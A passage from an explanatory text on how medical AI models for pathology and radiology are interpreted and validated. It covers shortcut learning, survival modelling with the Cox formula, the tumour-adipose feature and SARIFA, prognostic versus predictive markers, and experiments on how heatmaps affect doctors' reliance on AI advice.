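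Tonsils are full of lymphocytes, and virus-related cancers often start there, so the model may have learned to recognise tonsil tissue. That rule would be right often enough to raise the AUC, but it would fail on a patient whose tonsil cancer has another cause. A pathologist looking at a single heatmap would have had little reason to object. The researchers saw the pattern only when they compared many slides and knew where each had come from.

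In a third group, the model relied mostly on tumour cells, and a pathologist could find none of the usual signs of infection on five virus-positive slides. It is hard to tell whether the model found a sign that pathologists do not know or used a shortcut based on something else these slides had in common.

Biomarkers can also act as shortcuts for one another. If two mutations tend to occur together, a model trained to predict one may learn the appearance of the other, and its heatmap will highlight real tumour whichever one it has learned. Dawood and colleagues studied this problem in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026). Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology — or hidden bias?* reports that accuracy often fell where the usual correlations were absent. The researchers concluded that current models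 cannot replace molecular tests but might help decide which patients need one.

Laboratories differ in their stains and scanners, and these differences remain in the feature vectors that a foundation model produces. Schirris and colleagues cite evidence that pathology foundation models memorise the medical centre a slide came from, and that centre-specific patterns were predictive in some survival models. If one hospital treats mostly early cancers and another mostly advanced ones, a model can predict survival fairly well by identifying the hospital.

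Heatmaps are poorly suited to detecting when a model relies on a hospital's stain signature, because a slight difference in stain covers the whole slide and no region stands out. The software will still rank the patches, and the brightest may well be tumour. Developers are more likely to find the problem if they measure accuracy separately within each hospital, where the signature cannot help the model, and on slides from hospitals that contributed no training data.

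## Cohort studies that explain survival predictions

Developers can train a tumour detector on slides that pathologists have already diagnosed, but a survival model also needs data on what happened to patients over the following years. Many of those patients are still alive or out of contact when training begins. Statisticians developed methods for handling incomplete follow-up long before slide models existed, and researchers use measures from those methods to judge survival models and explanations of them.

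### Learning from patients who are still alive

Suppose that a study follows three patients after surgery for bowel cancer.

| Patient | Last known event | Time since surgery |
|---|---|---|
| A | Died of the cancer | 1 year |
| B | Alive at last contact | 2 years |
| C | Died of the cancer | 4 years |

Patient B's record is censored, meaning the researchers know that B survived for at least two years but not what happened afterwards. Leaving B out would discard that information and bias the data towards patients who died, but counting B as a long-term survivor would be a guess.

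The Cox model avoids both mistakes by working with the hazard, the rate of death at a given moment among patients who are still alive and under observation:

$$
h(t\mid X)=h_0(t)\,e^{f(X)}
$$

All patients share the baseline hazard *h*₀. In a slide model, *X* stands for a patient's slides, *f* is the neural network and *f*(*X*) is the risk score. Training searches for the network that gives the highest value to a product with one fraction for every death:

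$$
\prod_{i\,:\,\text{died}}\frac{e^{f(X_i)}}{\sum_{j\,:\,T_j\ge T_i}e^{f(X_j)}}
$$

Here patient *i* died at time *T*ᵢ, and the sum covers everyone still under observation at that time. If all three patients have the same score, the fraction for A's death is 1/3. If the network raises A's score until the exponential is 4 for A and 1 for each of the others, the fraction becomes 4/6. Training therefore raises the scores of patients who die early relative to those who outlive them. Patient B counts in the denominator of A's fraction but is no longer under observation when C dies. That leaves only C, so C's fraction is 1 whatever the score, and that death does not affect training. The baseline hazard cancels out of every fraction, so training does not require estimating it.

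The method assumes that patients leave observation for reasons unrelated to their risk. If the sickest patients stopped attending the clinic, the scores would be misleading.

The hazard ratio of four in the example means that A's hazard is four times B's, not that A is four times as likely to die by a given date. If 80% of a reference group survive for five years, 0.8², or 64%, of a group with twice the hazard would survive that long. The share who die would therefore be 36% instead of 20%, which is less than double.

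The concordance index, or C-index, measures how well the scores rank patients. It is the share of usable pairs in which the patient who died first had the higher score, and it uses the same scale as the AUC. Patient A forms usable pairs with B and C because both were known to be alive when A died. B and C are not a usable pair because B may have died before C or long after. A model that ranked B highest, then A, then C would get one of the two usable pairs right and score 0.5. Some researchers instead report a five-year AUC, which compares patients who died of the cancer within five years with those who did not, and would have to exclude patient B.

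### Why a survival heatmap is harder to check

Heatmaps are harder to check for survival predictions than for tumour detection. A pathologist can outline a tumour and compare the outline with the heatmap, but nobody can outline the tissue that will decide whether a patient dies four years later. The only label is a date, which also depends on the patient's treatment, age and other illnesses. One patient's outcome also cannot refute a prediction. If a model puts the risk of death at 20% and the patient dies, the model may still be right, because one in five such patients is expected to die.

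Deletion tests still work on survival models, but a heatmap can accurately show what a model relies on even if the model has learned something irrelevant to survival. Researchers therefore look for a tissue feature they can name, measure it in every patient in a cohort, and calculate how much of the model's score it accounts for. They can then test whether the same feature, measured without the model, predicts survival in other patients.

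### The Graz model and its 200 clusters

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, using slides from the Medical University of Graz in Austria. They chose patients with stage II cancer, which has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, and stage III cancer, which has reached the lymph nodes. Chemotherapy after surgery is standard in stage III. In stage II it helps only a small subset of patients, whom doctors cannot reliably identify.

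The team, mostly from Google Health, developed the model on 27,300 slides from 3,652 patients. One network found the tumour and nearby tissue. A second network converted each patch, about half a millimetre wide, into a feature vector, averaged the vectors without attention weights, and turned the average into a risk score. The researchers trained it with the Cox formula above. They tested the model on 1,239 other patients from the same period, 1984 to 2007, and on 738 patients from 2008 to 2013. The outcome was death from colorectal cancer. About 10% of the test patients had died of something else within five years, so the researchers left them out of the AUC but treated them as censored in the other measures.

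The model's five-year AUC was 0.70 in the first test group and 0.69 in the second, which is much better than guessing but far from perfect. Among patients with the same tumour stage, the AUC was lower, at 0.66 to 0.68. Using the slides alone, the model predicted survival about as well as nine standard clinical features, such as tumour stage, grade and age, which gave AUCs of about 0.68. Combining the model with those features did somewhat better than either alone, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72.

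Wulczyn and colleagues fitted a regression and found that the nine features, including stage and grade, explained only 18% of the variation in the model's scores in both test groups, so the scores were not just a restatement of those features.

To explain the rest, the researchers needed features that nobody had defined in advance. They used a separate network, trained to judge whether ordinary photographs look alike, to describe 100,000 tumour patches. A clustering algorithm then sorted these patches into 200 clusters of similar appearance. The researchers assigned every tumour patch in the test groups to its nearest cluster and fitted a regression to predict the risk scores from the percentage of each patient's patches in each cluster. The 200 clusters explained 73% of the variation in risk scores in the first test group and 80% in the second. Ten of them, selected for how much they explained,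 accounted for 57% and 61%.

The contrast with 18% is not very surprising, because the model averages its patches before a final weighted sum, which makes a patient's score in effect the average of the patch scores. If patches that look alike get similar scores, the mix of patch types must explain most of the variation in patient scores. The result confirms that the clusters describe what the model responds to, but it would have been much the same if the model had learned something useless. Pathologists described only the ten selected clusters, so their descriptions cover about 60% of the variation.

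Those descriptions mostly made medical sense. Clusters that raised the score contained small or solid groups of more abnormal tumour cells, and clusters that lowered it contained tumour that still formed glands and tubules. But one of the ten clusters, associated with lower scores, consisted of out-of-focus areas, mostly of low-grade tumour. The low-grade tumour may fully explain this association, which was not significant in the second test group. Still, the clustering revealed a possible scanning artefact that a list of clinical features would not have shown.

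### The tumour-adipose feature

The cluster with the highest risk scores showed small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells beside substantial fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named it the tumour-adipose feature. Its patches had an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster. Patches in which pathologists had marked tumour inside blood or lymph vessels, a recognised danger sign, averaged 1.03.

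The researchers then ranked patients without the survival model, using only the amount of this feature that the clustering software measured in their tumours.

| Patients | Five-year AUC, whole model | Five-year AUC, tumour-adipose feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stage II, 1984–2007 | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Stage II, 2008–2013 | 0.663 | 0.634 |
| Stage III, 1984–2007 | 0.655 | 0.629 |
| Stage III, 2008–2013 | 0.655 | 0.682 |
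| Both stages, 1984–2007 | 0.698 | 0.661 |
| Both stages, 2008–2013 | 0.686 | 0.682 |

One feature that a person can see predicted survival nearly as well as the whole network, and in one row of the table it did better, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. Fat lies outside the bowel's muscle layer, so tumour beside fat may simply be tumour that has grown deep, which pathologists already record. Wulczyn and colleagues checked this by looking only at tumours in one depth category, T3, and the feature still predicted survival. T3 covers a range of depths, however, so the check does not completely rule out depth as the explanation.

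To test whether people could learn to see the feature, two pathologists and three other members of the research team studied 50 examples and practised on 50 more patches with feedback. They then judged 200 new patches, half of which came from the cluster. The pathologists agreed with the clustering software on 87.0% and 90.5% of the new patches, and the other three on 90.0% to 95.5%. The test was easier than real work because half the patches contained the feature and nobody had to search a whole slide for it.

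### Pathologists score the feature themselves

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested the feature in another country without using a computer to detect it. Two pathologists in Monza, Italy, learned it from the published patches, then examined glass slides from 258 patients under an ordinary microscope without knowing the outcomes. They recorded the feature as absent, in one place, in several places, or widespread. They found it in 120 patients, and it was widespread in 63 of them.

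The researchers decided before looking at the outcomes to count the feature as present if it appeared in several places or was widespread. After adjustment for stage, the feature was associated with a 55% higher hazard of death from any cause (hazard ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). The hazard ratio for death from colorectal cancer was 1.86, but this result was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 3.62). The available records showed only 36 deaths from colorectal cancer, which is few for such an analysis.

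With the categories separated, patients with the feature in one place or in several died at about the same rate as patients without it. Widespread involvement raised the hazard of death from any cause by 87% and more than doubled the hazard of death from the cancer (hazard ratio 2.29, interval 1.09 to 4.70). Reporting every small focus would therefore alarm many patients unnecessarily.

The two pathologists gave 72% of patients the same grade on the four-grade scale. When the grades were reduced to widespread or not, they agreed on 90% of patients, with a kappa of 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues compare this with published kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for tumour in lymph and blood vessels on the routine stain, a feature pathologists regularly report. But the comparison favours the new feature, because two pathologists from the same hospital who had calibrated their judgements together should agree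 better than strangers.

### The same sign, found at the microscope

While the Google team was training its model, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, noticed during routine work that aggressive bowel tumours often lay directly against fat cells, with no scar tissue or inflammation in between. In *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021) defined a tumour as SARIFA-positive if at least one gland, or a group of five or more tumour cells, touches fat at the tumour's advancing edge without any such reaction. Checking a slide took 21 seconds on average, and agreement between the two pathologists was high, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.77 in two groups of patients.

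The first survival results were mixed. In the earlier group of 196 patients, those with SARIFA-positive tumours had 3.5 times the hazard of death from colon cancer after adjustment for other features, with a wide confidence interval of 1.3 to 9.1. In the later group of 253, SARIFA positivity did not independently predict overall survival or distant spread, which Martin and colleagues attributed partly to shorter follow-up.

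The history matters because two independent discoveries of the same sign are better evidence than one. Bräutigam, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating artificial intelligence (AI) into colorectal cancer reporting*, write that the AI feature "was then translated into" SARIFA. Martin and colleagues, from the Augsburg group, instead trace the idea to their own diagnostic work and cite the Google study as a similar finding. They had looked through that study's sample images and judged most, but not all, to be SARIFA.

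Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, measured how often tumour-adipose patches met the SARIFA definition. All 25 of the most typical patches did, as did 66.9% of the 175 patches they reviewed from the original study. None of the 125 comparison patches did. In most of the mismatched patches, a strip of scar tissue or inflammation separated the tumour from the fat. A few had no tumour near the fat, only inflammatory cells or nerve tissue that resembled tumour. The cluster was therefore broader than its name suggests, as expected from software that groups patches by general appearance.

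The same researchers used this difference to test which part of the feature matters. Among 138 American patients without SARIFA, 45 had tumour close to fat but not touching it, and their survival was not significantly worse than that of the other 93. Direct contact may therefore be the important part. But with so few patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the 45 patients tended to have worse overall survival (*p* = 0.22).

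Larger studies have since strengthened the case for SARIFA. Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival*, found adjusted hazard ratios of 1.75 and 2.09 for death from the cancer in two cohorts totalling 1,876 patients. Agreement among eight readers averaged a kappa of 0.80. A meta-analysis by Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled seven cohorts with 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77, with an interval of 1.55 to 2.01. Results were similar across the cohorts, but all of them were retrospective, and the researchers who proposed the sign took part in many of the studies and in the meta-analysis. There were too few studies to test whether negative results had gone unpublished.

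### From explaining the score to explaining the disease

The feature accounts for part of the model's score, and it predicts survival when people measure it without the model. Neither finding establishes that contact with fat makes a tumour more dangerous, so the evidence is strong for only some of the steps needed to conclude that the model revealed how bowel cancer kills.

A tumour's aggressiveness could instead cause its contact with fat, in which case removing the fat would not make the tumour less dangerous. A tumour that spreads in small, loose groups and provokes little reaction from surrounding tissue will reach fat more often than one that advances as a solid front. Wulczyn and colleagues raise this possibility, along with a link to obesity. SARIFA-positive tumours also have more lymph node spread and higher grades. Researchers adjust for these differences when they calculate hazard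 ratios, but the adjustment is limited by what the hospital recorded and how precisely.

Laboratory evidence gives the causal account some support. Fat cells can supply fatty acids that tumour cells burn for energy, and Reitsam and colleagues found in 2024 that tumours with the tumour-adipose feature had higher activity of *FABP4* and *CD36*, two genes involved in handling fat. But they measured gene activity in whole pieces of tissue, and fat cells use both genes heavily, so a sample with more fat would give the same result even if the tumour cells had not changed. This objection is weaker against the group's earlier work, which found raised levels of the corresponding proteins. Tapiainen and colleagues found fewer T cells, which can attack tumours, in SARIFA-positive cancers. In their meta-analysis, Reitsam and colleagues leave open whether such a weakened immune response comes before the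 contact with fat or results from it.

A causal test would have to disrupt the contact and check whether the disease changed. In ovarian cancer, blocking the *FABP4* protein has reduced tumours in laboratory experiments, but nobody has shown this in patients with bowel cancer. SARIFA also does not necessarily predict survival in cancers of other organs. In *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer*, Mikhaleva, Martynova and colleagues (2026) found only one prostate cohort, of 301 men, and its SARIFA-positive patients did not have significantly worse survival.

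A pathologist can still use the sign to estimate risk, since a reliable marker need not be a cause. Whether the sign is a cause matters when someone proposes a drug that targets the mechanism. It also matters in new groups of patients, where a marker that is not a cause can fail in the same way a shortcut does.

### How the scores hold up elsewhere

The Graz model was tested only at one hospital in Graz. The second test group came from later years, so it can show whether the model holds up over time but not whether it works in other laboratories. The AUC was similar because the model ranked patients almost equally well in both periods, but survival among high-risk patients differed. With the same cut-off for high risk, 73% of high-risk stage II patients in the first group survived their cancer for five years, compared with 57% in the second. The high-risk groups were small, so chance may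 account for part of this 16-percentage-point difference. Even so, a doctor who gave the older figure to a patient in the second group would have overestimated the survival rate.

Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, examined a different model in more than 4,000 patients. Its developers had trained it on German patients, using attention-based multiple instance learning, and tested it on patients from another German hospital, Australia and the United States. In the 244 American patients with complete data, the C-index for progression-free survival was 0.607, meaning the model put about 61% of usable pairs of patients in the right order. This leaves a great deal of uncertainty about any one patient, although the scores remained prognostic in most subgroups and the developers had earlier reported that they generalised well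 across all the cohorts.

This second model also responded to contact with fat. In 349 patients, SARIFA-positive tumours had about eight times the odds of being labelled high-risk, after allowing for depth and lymph node spread. This helps confirm the earlier finding because a different group built the model, using different data and a different design. The three features together explained 29.6% of the variation in scores, so a pathologist who knew all three still could not account for most of it. Higher scores also went with cancer in the lymph nodes, although the model analysed only the original tumour. It must have detected signs in the tumour that tend to accompany spread.

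Among the American patients, the model placed Black patients in the high-risk group more often than chance would explain (*p* = 0.015), though the numbers were small. This could reflect a real difference in outcomes or an error in the model, and researchers would have to compare predicted with actual survival within each group to tell which.

AI models have lost accuracy when tested in new hospitals, even on tasks easier than predicting survival. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, describe a leading prostate cancer detector whose AUC fell from 0.99 on its own test set to 0.93 on more than 12,000 slides from elsewhere. A survival model has to handle differences between slides as well as differences in surgery, chemotherapy and general health that affect how long patients live.

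### Slide tests that doctors can order

Companies have begun to sell prognostic slide tests, generally with much less explanation than the Graz study provides. One is Histotype Px Colorectal, which developed from a model that researchers trained on 828 patients and validated on 1,122 with stage II or III bowel cancer. Ten networks analyze the slide and together assign the patient to a risk group. Bräutigam and colleagues list the biological basis of its result as unknown. A related model, CAPAI, combines the slide result with the pathologist's own staging markers, so a doctor can see part of what the combined result is based on. The ASCO Post's *Validation of Pathology AI Integration Tool for Risk Stratification* covers an interim report on CAPAI from a nationwide Dutch study.

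ArteraAI Prostate, which is further along, combines digitised biopsy slides with clinical information such as the man's age, PSA level (prostate-specific antigen, a protein measured in blood), Gleason score and tumour stage. Esteva and colleagues (2022), in *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning*, developed the approach on data from 5,654 men in five randomised trials of radiotherapy. In men held back for testing, it ranked outcomes 9% to 15% better, in relative terms, than the standard risk groups in American guidelines. Trial data have advantages over hospital archives because many centres contribute slides and investigators record treatment and follow-up according to a protocol.

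In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the software to predict long-term outcomes in prostate cancer that has not spread, using its De Novo route for new types of device with no approved equivalent. Doctors can compare the software's risk estimate with PSA, Gleason score and stage, but they cannot confirm it on the slide the way a pathologist can confirm the tumour-adipose feature. They therefore have to base their trust in the test on how well its predictions matched outcomes in the trials.

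### Predicting the outcome and predicting who benefits

Doctors order these tests to choose a treatment, but they can't make that choice from a good forecast alone. Oncologists call a marker prognostic if it predicts how patients will fare, and predictive if it identifies patients for whom a particular treatment works better or worse. The invented figures below show the share of patients whose cancer returns.

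| Group | Without chemotherapy | With chemotherapy | Recurrences prevented per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10% | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| High risk, usual response | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| High risk, resistant tumour | 40% | 40% | 0 |

In the first two rows, chemotherapy prevents a quarter of recurrences. A purely prognostic marker is useful there because treatment prevents recurrence in four times as many high-risk patients as low-risk patients. In the last row, the same high-risk label would lead doctors to give a toxic treatment with no benefit. The forecast without chemotherapy is identical in the second and third rows, so only a comparison of treated and untreated patients can distinguish them.

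According to Mikhaleva and colleagues, such proof requires researchers to compare the treatment's effect in marker-positive and marker-negative patients and formally test whether the two effects differ (a test of interaction), preferably in a randomised trial.

SARIFA-status has not been shown to predict which patients benefit from further treatment after surgery. *Prognostic and Predictive Value of SARIFA-status Within Molecular Subgroups of Colorectal Cancer* (Reitsam, Offermans and colleagues, 2025) compared surgery alone with surgery plus further treatment in 730 Dutch patients with advanced disease. Further treatment was associated with a 41% lower hazard of death from the cancer among SARIFA-positive patients (hazard ratio 0.59, confidence interval 0.44 to 0.79), but with no benefit among SARIFA-negative patients. However, the test of interaction was not significant, so the data are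 compatible with the same benefit in both groups. Doctors also chose who got further treatment, and they tend to choose younger and fitter patients, who live longer anyway.

Evidence from gene activity suggests the opposite. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues used a program trained on laboratory cancer cells to estimate how tumours would respond to drugs. It predicted that tumours with high slide-based risk scores would resist oxaliplatin, a standard drug for bowel cancer. An earlier analysis had predicted the same for SARIFA-positive tumours. If these predictions are right, patients with the worst outlook would benefit less from oxaliplatin. The two findings may be compatible, because the Dutch patients fell ill between 1986 and 2006, mostly before the drug became standard treatment after surgery. The current findings give doctors no basis for using SARIFA to decide whether to offer chemotherapy.

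The Dutch study of CAPAI included only patients who had no chemotherapy, so the effects of chemotherapy do not distort its results. It can therefore show how patients fare without the drugs, which a doctor needs to know before leaving them out for someone at low risk. It cannot measure how much high-risk patients would gain from them.

Spratt and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, trained an ArteraAI model to identify men who benefit from adding a short course of hormone therapy to radiotherapy. They tested it on 1,594 men from a trial that had assigned this therapy at random and was not used in training. In the one-third of men whom the model labelled positive, hormone therapy cut the hazard of distant spread by about two-thirds (hazard ratio 0.34, interval 0.19 to 0.63). In the others it made little difference (0.92,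 interval 0.59 to 1.43). The difference in effect between the two groups was statistically significant (interaction *p* = 0.01).

This evidence supports a treatment decision much more strongly than any of the colorectal studies do, even though the colorectal feature is far easier to explain. But it comes from a single validation trial, which recruited men between 1994 and 2001 and used lower radiation doses than are now standard. Better radiotherapy may have changed how much benefit hormone therapy adds for men with either label.

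## Experiments comparing AI advice with and without an explanation

A test of an explanation needs a comparison group of doctors who see the AI's advice without the explanation. Suppose doctors grade 80% of cases correctly on their own, and 86% when the screen shows the AI's grade and a heatmap. The six-point gain is the combined effect of the grade and the heatmap. If another group saw only the grade and also scored 86%, the heatmap would have added nothing.

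Overall accuracy can still be misleading, because an explanation may affect doctors differently when the advice is right than when it is wrong. In the invented figures below, a heatmap makes doctors agree with the AI more often, whether the advice is right or wrong.

| | Accuracy when AI is right | Accuracy when AI is wrong | Overall, if AI is right 90% of the time | Overall, if AI is right 70% of the time |
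|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 92% | 50% | 87.8% | 79.4% |
| Advice with heatmap | 95% | 38% | 89.3% | 77.9% |

The heatmap would look helpful in a study with the better model and harmful in a study with the worse one, although the doctors respond to it the same way in both. A heatmap that helped them judge the advice would raise their accuracy when the advice is wrong without lowering it when the advice is right.

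Pathologists' accuracy with AI advice can be much lower when the advice is wrong than when it is right. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, pathologists classified 76% of grade 3 liver cancers correctly without help. With the assistant, they classified 94.7% correctly when its prediction was right and 31.0% when it was wrong. Part of that gap may exist because the slides the model misclassified were also harder for people.

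### A Gleason study that could not isolate the overlay

*Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020) is an influential demonstration that AI helps pathologists grade prostate cancer, but it had no group that saw the AI's advice without an explanation. Fourteen readers first graded 100 biopsies unaided. At least three months later, they graded the same 100 and 60 new ones with AI assistance. The new biopsies let the team check whether having seen a case before affected the readers' grading.

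During the assisted reading, the viewer showed a copy of each biopsy beside the original. On the copy, the system had outlined the malignant glands and coloured pattern 3 yellow, pattern 4 orange and pattern 5 red. The readers also saw the system's Gleason score, Grade Group and the percentage of each pattern.

With AI assistance, the readers' agreement with the expert reference standard rose from a kappa of 0.799 to 0.872 (*p* = 0.019, based on the 100 biopsies graded both with and without AI). This kappa uses quadratic weights, which penalise a disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing Grade Group 1 with Grade Group 3 counts four times as much as confusing it with Grade Group 2. In a later test on 87 biopsies from elsewhere, kappa rose from 0.733 to 0.786. In both tests, the readers with AI did better as a group than the AI alone.

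The coloured overlay may explain that last result. Bulten and colleagues point out that ink, cutting artefacts and non-prostate tissue can cause errors in a grading system, many of which a person easily spots. A pathologist who sees a fold in the tissue coloured as pattern 5 has an obvious reason to overrule the grade. But readers who saw only the Grade Group might have improved just as much by looking again whenever it differed from their own grade. Every assisted reader had both the grade and the overlay, so the study cannot separate these possibilities. The assisted reading also always came second, so some of the improvement could be due to practice.

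### Telling pathologists about the algorithm

Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, included the comparison that the earlier study lacked. In an online experiment, 116 pathologists and students each assessed the Gleason grade of 12 prostate biopsies. Four biopsies came without advice, and four came with a recommended grade that participants believed an algorithm had produced. The last four came with a recommended grade, the algorithm's accuracy rate and information on how it reached decisions.

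Participants graded 87% of biopsies correctly without advice and 92% with it. Each participant graded only four biopsies per condition, so the difference amounts to one extra correct grade for every five people. The information about the algorithm made no significant difference. Participants also decided faster with advice.

The published odds ratio for the effect of advice is 13.30, but accuracies of 87% and 92% correspond to an odds ratio of only about 1.7. The experiment's preprint, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence, With and Without Information, on Pathologists’ Decisions*, reports a regression that allowed for differences between participants and between images. Such a model can give a larger ratio than the raw percentages, but the gap here is very wide, so the percentages are the safer guide to how much the advice helped.

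Meyer and colleagues tested pathologists with a mock-up algorithm that always recommended the correct consensus grade, according to CAP Today's *Use of artificial intelligence in clinical diagnosis* (2022). A participant could have scored perfectly by copying every recommendation without looking at the slide. The researchers varied what participants knew about the algorithm's accuracy, but not the accuracy itself. They concluded that pathologists are willing to rely on AI whatever its accuracy or explanation. Their design supports only a narrower conclusion, because participants never received wrong advice and the experiment didn't measure how they would have handled it.

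The advice was also always correct, so the explanation could improve accuracy only by persuading participants to accept more recommendations, and they already gave the recommended grade about 92% of the time. The explanation consisted of an accuracy rate and a description of the model, which, unlike a heatmap, are the same for every slide. A pathologist could use it to judge how far to trust the tool on average, but not whether the tool had misgraded a particular biopsy.

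Participants who thought AI useful in general relied more on the advice, but their opinions of this particular tool did not predict how much they relied on it. A hospital could not count on an information sheet to make its pathologists adjust their reliance to each product. The sample limits how far this finding applies, because the researchers recruited through an open Facebook group without verifying participants' credentials, and the students among them had less experience to weigh against the advice.

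### A faithful heatmap for grading brain tumours

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to grade gliomas, a common family of brain tumours. Each surgeon looked at up to 25 MRI scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma (grade IV) or a less aggressive grade II or III glioma. Pathology had already established the true grade, and the AI's advice was right for some scans and wrong for others.

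For each scan, the surgeon first gave an unaided judgement, then saw the AI's prediction and could change the answer, then saw a heatmap and could change it again. When doctors see AI output only after recording their own diagnosis, it is called a second read. The researchers compared 16 ways of making heatmaps and chose SmoothGrad, which averages gradient-based maps over slightly altered copies of an image, because it scored highest for faithfulness to this model. A poor result would therefore be harder to attribute to a bad choice of heatmap method.

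The surgeons' average accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with the AI's prediction (*p* = 0.002). Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant (*p* = 0.35). The AI alone scored 88.0%, about the same as the surgeons with AI. The counts of individual decisions also show the surgeons' accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

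| | AI right (670 decisions) | AI wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 86.0% | 56.2% |
| With AI prediction | 91.3% | 47.2% |
| With prediction and heatmap | 91.9% | 48.3% |

Almost all the change in both columns came from showing the prediction. Surgeons changed 44 answers after seeing it, always to agree with the AI. Of those changes, 36 were correct and the other eight replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. The heatmap then led surgeons to change only 13 of 759 decisions, nine of them correctly. Before they saw it, the surgeon and the AI agreed on the wrong grade in 47 decisions, and the heatmap led surgeons to correct three of these. In two other decisions, a surgeon who had rejected the AI's wrong advice accepted it after seeing the heatmap.

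The figures in the column for wrong predictions are less reliable than the number of decisions suggests. The AI was 88% accurate on 25 scans, so it was wrong on three, and all 89 decisions concern those three patients. These cases were difficult, since unaided surgeons did only slightly better than guessing, and a different set of mistakes could have produced a different result.

The order of events also made it hard for the heatmap to have an effect. The surgeon had already answered twice when the heatmap appeared, and people tend to stay near an answer they have seen or given, which psychologists call anchoring. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate anchoring from the effect of the heatmap, and they suggest showing some participants the explanation before the prediction.

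Interviews and comments suggest another reason for the small effect. Surgeons used the heatmap to find features they might have overlooked, but it did not show how those features had affected the AI's advice. One surgeon wondered whether a highlighted area was dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, then noticed that a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere was not highlighted. The surgeon could not explain the difference. Others could not tell why highlighted areas outside the tumour mattered.

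A convincing heatmap was also not a dependable sign of a correct prediction. Surgeons rated how well each map matched their own judgement on a scale from 0 to 10. Among four published examples, one map for a correct prediction averaged 3.1 and one for an incorrect prediction averaged 6.7. Jin and colleagues question the reference label of the second scan, so the contrast may partly reflect an error in the data. Even so, surgeons who judged predictions by how well the map matched their own view would have rejected correct advice on the first scan.

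Before showing each heatmap, the researchers asked whether the surgeon wanted to see it. Two-thirds of the surgeons wanted it for fewer than 30% of scans, and they were much more likely to want it when they disagreed with the AI. In practice, surgeons might not open the heatmap when they and the AI make the same mistake, because no disagreement would prompt them to look, even though these are the cases where it could help most.

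### Adding explanations to mammography advice

In Jin's study, the same surgeons saw every condition. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) instead randomly assigned radiologists to groups that had access to different explanations from the start. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, using scores from 1 (normal) to 5 (strongly suggests cancer).

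One group could see only the suggested score. A second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open the heatmap and a bar chart of case attributes. The chart showed how much features such as the shape, margin and density of a mass, and the patient's age, supposedly shifted the suggestion towards benign or malignant. Another four groups had all the explanations but watched different introductory videos about AI, or none. The 92 radiologists examined 15 cases each and scored each breast separately, which produced 2,760 decisions.

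Each radiologist could consult 30 suggestions, and the researchers had made eight of them wrong, six by one point and two by two points. Across all seven groups, radiologists gave the correct score 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Their average errors also tended to match the errors in the suggestions in size and direction.

Diagnostic error did not differ significantly between the groups with and without explanations. The 78% and 28% are pooled figures, so they don't show the results for each explanation group. The paper describes the study as a pilot. If the seven groups were about equal in size, each had around 13 radiologists, and a study that small could miss a moderate benefit or harm.

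The experiment also had no group that worked without AI. Radiologists who chose not to open the suggestion were correct 61% of the time, compared with 65% for those who opened it, but this comparison is a poor substitute for a control group because radiologists often skipped the advice when a case was obviously normal or abnormal. Wrong advice evidently influenced the scores, but the experiment cannot show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

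A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by marking the areas most likely to be abnormal. They were therefore plausible by design but could not be faithful, since there was no model for them to reflect. Jin and colleagues had chosen their heatmap for its faithfulness. Neither kind produced a measurable gain, so the disappointing results are less likely to be due to one bad type of heatmap.

Radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, and the most common sequence was to look at the heatmap first and the suggested score second. In that order, the heatmap directs radiologists to part of the image before they have seen any advice for it to explain. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that this may make radiologists concentrate on the marked area and neglect the rest, which could help explain why they overestimated suspicion more often than they underestimated it.

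In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022), Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues showed four radiologists a heatmap first, then the AI's prediction and its percentage certainty. The radiologists judged 200 breast lesions, about half of them malignant, from cropped mammograms. All the lesions had a BI-RADS score of 4, meaning suspicious enough for a biopsy, so they were harder to classify than ordinary screening images.

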